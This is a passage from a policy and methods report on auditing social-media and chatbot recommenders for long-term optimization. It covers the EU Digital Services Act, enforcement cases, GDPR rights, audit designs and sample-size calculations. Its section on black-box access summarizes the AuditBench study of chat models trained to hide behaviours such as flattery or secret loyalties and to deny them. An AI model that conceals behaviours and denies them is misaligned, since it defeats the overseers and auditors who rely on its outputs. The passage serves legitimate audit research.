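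Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and tools, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu provided tables weighted towards numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests. Researchers can ask for data that a catalogue omits, but they first have to guess that it exists.

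### Applications so far and the fine against X

No coordinator had approved an application for internal data by 16 September 2026, according to Bruns, who cites a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. An application submitted on the first possible day would have reached the 80-day limit around the end of February. Weller said coordinators questioned researchers over several rounds before considering approval. Researchers must also submit a separate application for each platform and meet formal data-security standards. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, an article from December 2025, had warned that legal, technical and organisational barriers were hindering research.

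No coordinator has approved a request from researchers for access, so the main legal questions remain open. These include whether a company can withhold its objective as too secret to share and whether a launch memo counts as data.

Access to public data has been difficult too. According to Weller, platforms run very different application processes and disagree about which data count as public. The Commission has punished one company over such access, fining X €120 million in December 2025, in part for obstructing researchers. X's terms barred them from scraping even public data. The fine also covered X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements, but not how X ranks posts. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the act.

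The Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a search engine, because it can search the web and the act has no category for large AI services. The duties to assess risks, undergo audits and give researchers data apply to search engines as well as platforms. A researcher could therefore try to request the results of tests like OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-4o versions. But Article 27 applies only to online platforms, so the designation does not oblige OpenAI to state ChatGPT's main parameters. It is also unclear how far a request could extend to conversations that involve no searching. None of these rules cover companion apps with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

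### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission can investigate a recommender without waiting for researchers. Article 40(3) lets it require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. In 2026 the Commission used its enforcement powers against features that keep people watching.

In February the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. It objected to infinite scrolling, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. These also covered notifications and personalized recommendations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission*). The Commission wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and Stanciuc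 (2026, *EU*) put the possible fine at up to $12 billion.

In November the European Commission challenged TikTok's recommender more directly, accusing the company in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* of failing to deal with a "rabbit hole effect". The case concerns repeated videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image, according to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok had neither assessed the risks properly nor taken adequate measures against them. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports.

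Officials told journalists that they were addressing a business model built on engagement, and that they believed this was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) quotes a Commission statement that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. That mechanism needs no planning, since a ranker with a discount factor of 0 would do the same.

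Articles 34 and 35 concern the risks a design creates, so a company can break them by ignoring a harmful effect that nobody intended. The Commission therefore does not have to prove anything about the discount factor. This makes the law easier to enforce, but even a final decision against TikTok could leave its planning horizon unknown. The Commission may have seen TikTok's objectives during the investigation, but it can use data obtained under Article 40 only to monitor compliance, and must take account of trade secrets.

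The cases could still help researchers indirectly, by forcing companies to collect better evidence. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission called Meta's assessment of risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". The Commission also fined the shopping site Temu €200 million after finding that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommender promoted illegal products. If companies respond by running longer experiments on their users, researchers could request the results. Companies must also keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years.

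### What users can request for themselves

Data donation depends on users' rights under the GDPR. A person can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and the company normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. A separate right to portability lets people receive the data they have provided in a machine-readable format and pass it to someone else. This right applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

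The right to portability generally covers records of what a person did, such as the videos they watched, but not what the company inferred from those records. The right of access is broader, because an inference about an identifiable person is also personal data. If TikTok stored an estimate of how likely a user was to return next week, that user could ask for it, although TikTok might object that disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. Estimates obtained by volunteers would prove that TikTok predicted return visits, but not that the feed used the predictions.

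The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, along with the expected consequences of those decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about an Austrian credit check, that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right.

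A credit check is more clearly a significant decision than the choice of a video. In September 2026, however, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The guidelines conclude that showing someone particular content through a recommender could count as such a decision, especially if it can have serious consequences. A user whose feed had filled with videos about self-harm might therefore be able to demand an explanation. If the feed had favoured those videos because they brought similar people back, an honest explanation should include that. The guidelines do not bind courts, and one person's explanation would not reveal how the whole system ranks content.

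The guidelines could also make experiments on real users cleaner. The largest platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and the board considers that a platform should stop collecting data to profile people while they use that feed. Researchers could ask volunteers to use it for a month and then return to the personalized one. If the platform followed the guidelines, it would not update the volunteers' profiles during that month, so researchers could compare their personalized feeds before and after a long break from personalization.

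### Britain

British researchers can apply for internal data under the DSA because applicants do not have to be based in the EU, but they must study risks in the EU, not in Britain. The United Kingdom has no working equivalent of the DSA's Article 40(4). It kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so British users can download and donate their data much as EU users can.

Parliament has provided the legal basis for one. Boutopoulou explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set up a framework for research into online safety. In September 2026 an independent taskforce published recommendations on access to social media data, which Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, summarizes. It proposed three routes that would develop at different speeds:

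- **Scraping public data.** Clearer guidance for researchers could come soon, followed by legal protection for scraping in the public interest.
- **Data donation.** The taskforce wants to standardize donations, and eventually make them continuous instead of relying on files that users download once.
- **A statutory intermediary.** An independent body would accredit researchers and arrange secure access to data that companies hold. This would take the longest, because the government still has to settle its funding, governance and technical design.

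Continuous donation would be especially useful for studying effects over months, because researchers who received data every day would notice when a volunteer's visits became less frequent or stopped. Only the intermediary could provide experiment results or ranking objectives, and whether it does will depend on rules the government has not yet written.

The taskforce was responding partly to the loss of tools that X and Meta used to offer. CrowdTangle and X's free research interface gave researchers large amounts of public data, which let them follow how posts spread over long periods. Neither tool included ranking objectives or records of what each user had seen, so restoring them would not reveal what a feed optimizes for.

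## What a reliable test for planning would require

No regulator had given outside researchers a platform's internal records by September 2026, so auditors still depend on the methods described in earlier sections. The table compares what each method can contribute to a test for planning and gives the lengths of the studies already described.

| | Sock puppets | Data donations | Panels that only observe | Experiments on people's feeds | Repeated chatbot prompts |
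|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control over inputs** | High | None | None | Partial: researchers set the feed, people choose what to do with it | High |
| **Realism** | Low | High | High | High | Low |
| **Length of observation** | Up to 24 days | More than a year | Several months | Ten days to three months | A few exchanges |
| **Main error** | Bots behave unlike people, and platforms ban them | Few people donate, and nobody knows what they would have watched otherwise | Tastes and feeds change together | The platform may change its ranking midway | Short scripts miss long relationships |
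| **Strongest claim about effect** | An action changed the feed | A person's habits and feed changed together | A person's views and feed changed together | The feed changed people | A prompt changed the reply |
| **Strongest claim about objective** | The feed does more than match past viewing | Viewing patterns fit a goal such as time spent | The feed did not push most people toward a given kind of content | None from the feed alone | Replies tend to prolong the conversation |
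| **Strongest claim about horizon** | No rapid drift of the kind tested | None | No escalation in longer sessions | How long an effect lasts, but not whether anyone sought it | None beyond the conversation |

Sock puppets offer the control that a test for planning needs, but they are least convincing over long periods. Howard and colleagues concluded in their study for Ofcom that puppets work best for the first 10 to 20 interactions after someone joins a platform. The longer a puppet runs, the less its invented history resembles a real user's.

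### How many accounts a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether some signal from an account raises the share of one kind of video in its feed from 30% to 33%. By the usual standard, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If every video were an independent draw, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760 videos

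But videos in the same feed resemble one another, because the system chose them all for the same account. If each account sees 200 videos and the correlation between videos in the same account is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95

Each group therefore needs about 41,000 videos, or 206 accounts. An account's 200 videos provide only as much information as 18 independent ones.

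Watching for longer hardly helps. With 1,000 videos per account, the auditor would still need 192 accounts in each group, and no amount of viewing would bring the number below 188. The number depends much more on the correlation, rising from 56 accounts per group at 0.01 to about 770 at 0.2, so the correlation is worth measuring in a pilot.

Audits have been either large or long, but not both. The YouTube audit with 100,000 puppets followed only 20 recommendations from each. The 16-day TikTok audit had 68 accounts, divided among several topics and stances. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* comes closest to combining size and length, with 1,120 accounts on X over 24 days, but each combination of persona and profile had only 20 accounts. Under the assumptions above, comparing two groups of 20 could reliably detect a change from 30% to about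 40%, but not a much smaller one.

Pooling the personas made that audit far more precise. It estimated how an account's location affected the amount of extra political content in the algorithmic feed, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. This implies that it could reliably have detected an effect of about three points. A test for planning could pool accounts in the same way, but it would then miss effects that run in opposite directions for different users.

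Repeated testing raises the number of accounts an auditor needs, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. An auditor who checks the results ten times as the data come in, and stops at the first significant difference, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Testing 20 unrelated kinds of content once each gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 corrects for testing 20 kinds of content, but raises the requirement from 206 accounts per group to about 390.

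Changes to the algorithm increase the number of accounts needed even more. Running both groups at the same time prevents most false differences, but a change can still shrink a real one. Suppose the signal raises the share by three points until the platform updates its ranker halfway through the study, and has no effect after that. The average difference is then 1.5 points, and detecting it would take about 810 accounts per group.

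The study itself can also change the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform temporarily changed the content it showed people, as a digital well-being measure. The recommender learned from people's responses to the new content, and its later recommendations appear to have reversed the intended effect. A few hundred puppet accounts would probably have very little effect on a large platform's recommender, but an experiment on many real users could alter it.

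*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should respond to such changes by monitoring deployed systems continuously, estimating the risk that a system is violating a stated limit and updating the estimate as the system changes. This requires agreement on what counts as a violation. The paper cites the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, in which journalists and the developer used different definitions of fairness and reached opposite conclusions. An auditor looking for planning could face a similar dispute, and should state before collecting data which result would count as evidence of planning.

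### An illustrative test with departing accounts

The following test is an illustration that nobody has run. It assumes that an account's departure date affects future payoffs but not tonight's (an exclusion restriction).

The auditor gives several hundred accounts on a subscription video service identical viewing histories. Half are then set up to look like they will leave in three days, for example with a pass that expires then and cannot be renewed. The other half have passes with 60 days left. The auditor records the next 200 recommendations to each account without watching any of the videos, so the histories stay identical.

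Take the opening example again, with video A worth 10 minutes tonight and video B worth 4 tonight and 12 next week. For a departing account, those 12 minutes disappear. Four kinds of system would choose as follows:

| System | Account that stays | Account that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a weekly γ of 0.9 | B (4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8, against 10) | A (4 against 10) |
| Myopic system | A (4 against 10) | A (4 against 10) |
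| Myopic system with a fixed bonus of 7 for videos that attract follows | B (4 + 7 = 11, against 10) | B (4 + 7 = 11, against 10) |
| Myopic system with a personal forecast of later viewing | B (14.8 against 10) | A (4 against 10) |

If the two groups get different recommendations, the auditor cannot tell whether they came from the planner or the myopic system with a personal forecast. Identical recommendations could come from the plain myopic system, the one with a fixed bonus, or a planner that never receives the signal. The fixed bonus does change the recommendation from A to B, but an auditor who doesn't know the scores might conclude that B was the better video tonight.

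Two real systems with retention proxies might fall on opposite sides of this test. The first is Pinterest, where people save images and links called Pins. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that predicted which occasional users would become regular ones. Of the people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change, while light browsing across many topics predicted a lower chance of it once the researchers controlled for how much people had seen.

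Pinterest then added rewards based on such behaviour to its ranking models. One reward adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation until the session ends, discounting later actions. Someone whose account closes in three days can still save Pins tonight, so this reward might treat closing accounts the same as others. The test would then find no sign of planning, even though Pinterest designed the system to bring people back.

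Spotify's podcast recommender might respond to a signal that a listener's subscription is ending. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), it forecasts future listening from features of the show, the listener and the listener's history with the show. If those features included the signal, the forecast for a departing listener should fall.

The hardest part of the test is holding immediate interest equal. The auditor can make every account follow the same rules, but the service bases its predictions on real customers. If people with three days left tend to rush through favourite series, even a myopic system will recommend differently to them. The auditor can check for this by including pairs of videos that differ in appeal tonight but seem equally unlikely to bring anyone back. If the signal also changes the choice between those, the service has probably revised its predictions about tonight,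 and the comparison is invalid. Passing this check would not prove that the assumption holds for A and B.

The departure also has to be certain. If a planner can persuade a departing user to stay, it has a reason to show that user more of whatever builds habits, which could reverse the result.

Varying the departure date would show how far away a future event can be and still affect the system's choices. Suppose accounts leaving in three days get a different feed from those leaving in 30, but accounts leaving in 30 and 60 days get the same one. The feed then responds to something that happens within 30 days, and there is no sign that it responds to anything later. With four dates and 206 accounts for each, the auditor would need 824 accounts, all with copies of one history. The result would apply only to users with similar histories, so a convincing test would repeat this with several other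 histories.

A service might also sacrifice users' immediate interest in ways that this pair of videos would not reveal. According to internal documents reported by Der Spiegel and cited by AlgorithmWatch, TikTok's feed withheld some videos that users would find interesting because the frustration made the app more addictive. An auditor looking for this would need to know which videos TikTok had withheld.

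### The dispute over black-box access

The departing-account test fails to distinguish between systems that make the same choices. Many researchers have argued that auditors need more than a system's outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions, and that the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. It also argues that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's outputs on them without fixing the underlying fault.

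Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deeper access. White-box access exposes the model, including its weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material, such as code, training data, documentation and the results of internal evaluations.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. Black-box audits take their evidence directly from the system's behaviour, and the same test still works after a developer replaces the model. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient and that these audits "cannot speak to the intentions of AI developers".

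They also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption acts as a legal presumption. If the law presumed that a feed was myopic, an auditor who could see only the feed's choices could not disprove it, because some myopic reward fits almost any behaviour. A presumption that the feed planned ahead would instead require the company to produce evidence that it did not, such as the definitions of the feed's training targets.

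Later work has been mixed on the value of looking inside a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls for black-box access as a minimum, and predicts that access to internals and documents will become more important as auditors reach the limits of black-box testing. But Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found that looking inside a model did not always help. They trained 56 chat models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and to deny them. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with a black-box tool that used another model to generate many varied prompts. None of the white-box tools did as well as the best black-box ones.

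The behaviours planted in *AuditBench* appeared in the models' replies if the investigator found the right prompt, but a planning horizon may not appear in any output, however many prompts an auditor tries.

The most recent reply measures how far extra data can make up for missing access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit:

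- **Fairness.** To estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger analysis program helped much more than access to internals.
- **Manipulation.** Here a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, regardless of how much data they had. Access to raw scores and internal layers improved detection.
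- **Lies by language models.** On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 3,000 transcripts without internal access scored 0.90. Just 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer scored 0.92.

Data could replace access in the fairness audit because the predictions contained everything the auditor wanted to measure. Testing for planning is more like the manipulation audit. A planner and a myopic system with a perfect forecast give the same recommendations, so an auditor could not tell them apart by collecting more recommendations.

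White-box access might not separate them either. An auditor could inspect every weight in a ranker and find a number that predicts saves, without learning that engineers chose saves because saves predict return visits. Casper and colleagues' outside-the-box material is more useful for identifying the horizon, but even that might not be enough without agreed methods. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommenders at Berkeley, told AlgorithmWatch in 2022 that it was still unclear how an audit with full access would work or what it would report.

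### New ways of probing from outside

AI-driven accounts, like the 1,120 on X, let auditors create varied behaviour without writing a rule for every case. On X, the time each account spent on a post depended on how long the language model took to decide what to do, so a ranker that learns from viewing time could have been responding partly to the model's speed. This is a drawback for testing planning, and simple bots can avoid it. The researchers also told the accounts to act on at least one post in five, which many real users would not do.

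Steerability benchmarks measure how far users can move a recommender. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to find target items, shape an interest profile and move away from popular content. They used research models with data on films and toys, not live platforms. Even after 200 rounds, their best method found only about 55% of the target items. A steerability score does not show how far ahead a system optimizes, because both planners and myopic systems can be easy or hard to steer. An auditor could still use the score to identify kinds of video that are too hard to reach for a planning test to rely on.

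*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure for defining such measures. The auditor states what to change, which outcome matters and how to turn that outcome into a number. In the departing-account test, the auditor changes the end date of the pass, records which videos appear and calculates the difference in the share of videos like B. The paper also proposes measures that follow a user over several steps, such as how much someone could raise their chance of seeing a given item by changing their next few ratings.

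*Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations* (Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to identify a hidden recommender, and its method needs no record of what was recommended. The method starts with what users did and a list of candidate recommenders. It simulates what each candidate would have shown, trains a model to predict users' next actions from those simulated recommendations, and selects the candidate that gives the best predictions.

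In tests on synthetic data based on a network of more than five million academic papers, the method correctly identified the true recommender when it was a system called LightGCN. Its average prediction error was 0.090, compared with 0.145 for the closest rival, but the ranges of their errors across runs overlapped.

An auditor could in principle put two versions of a feed on the list, a myopic one with γ = 0 and one with γ = 0.9. The method would need a good simulation of both, and it would choose the better of the two even if neither was right. If the myopic version included a forecast of return visits, both would show people the same videos, so their behaviour would give no reason to prefer one.

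### Small disclosures that would help most

Researchers could answer more questions with full access to a platform's records than with any of these methods, but companies could make each method much more informative by releasing a small amount of data.

Sock-puppet audits would benefit most from having the ranker's predictions of immediate engagement for each video it showed and for the best alternative it passed over. In the departing-account test, auditors could then check whether the ranker predicted that both groups would engage equally with A and B in the short term. They could also see when a feed showed a video with lower predicted immediate engagement than the alternative, though not why.

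TikTok and other platforms could add a code to each donated history identifying the user's experimental group, without having to describe the experiment. Researchers could then compare donors whom the platform had randomly assigned to different rankers, which would help them separate the feed's influence from the donors' changing tastes.

Panels that only observe would benefit most if the system marked the items it chose at random. Systems that make such choices are already running small experiments, but data from a volunteer's browser don't show whether an item was chosen at random or because of a prediction. If researchers knew which items were random, and the probability of each being chosen, they could estimate how an item affected later visits, a quantity missing from the calculation with Maya and Leo. They would still need a very large panel, as Spotify's experience shows.

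In experiments on people's feeds, researchers most need a dated list of ranking changes. With that list, the researchers in Facebook's 2020 election experiment could have analysed the weeks before the emergency changes separately from the weeks after.

A version number on every chatbot reply would keep auditors from averaging over different models. If the company also disclosed whether it counted return visits when it chose that version, auditors would learn more about the optimization horizon than they can from repeated prompts. For each ranking change, feed companies could publish how many days they tested it and which result decided the launch.
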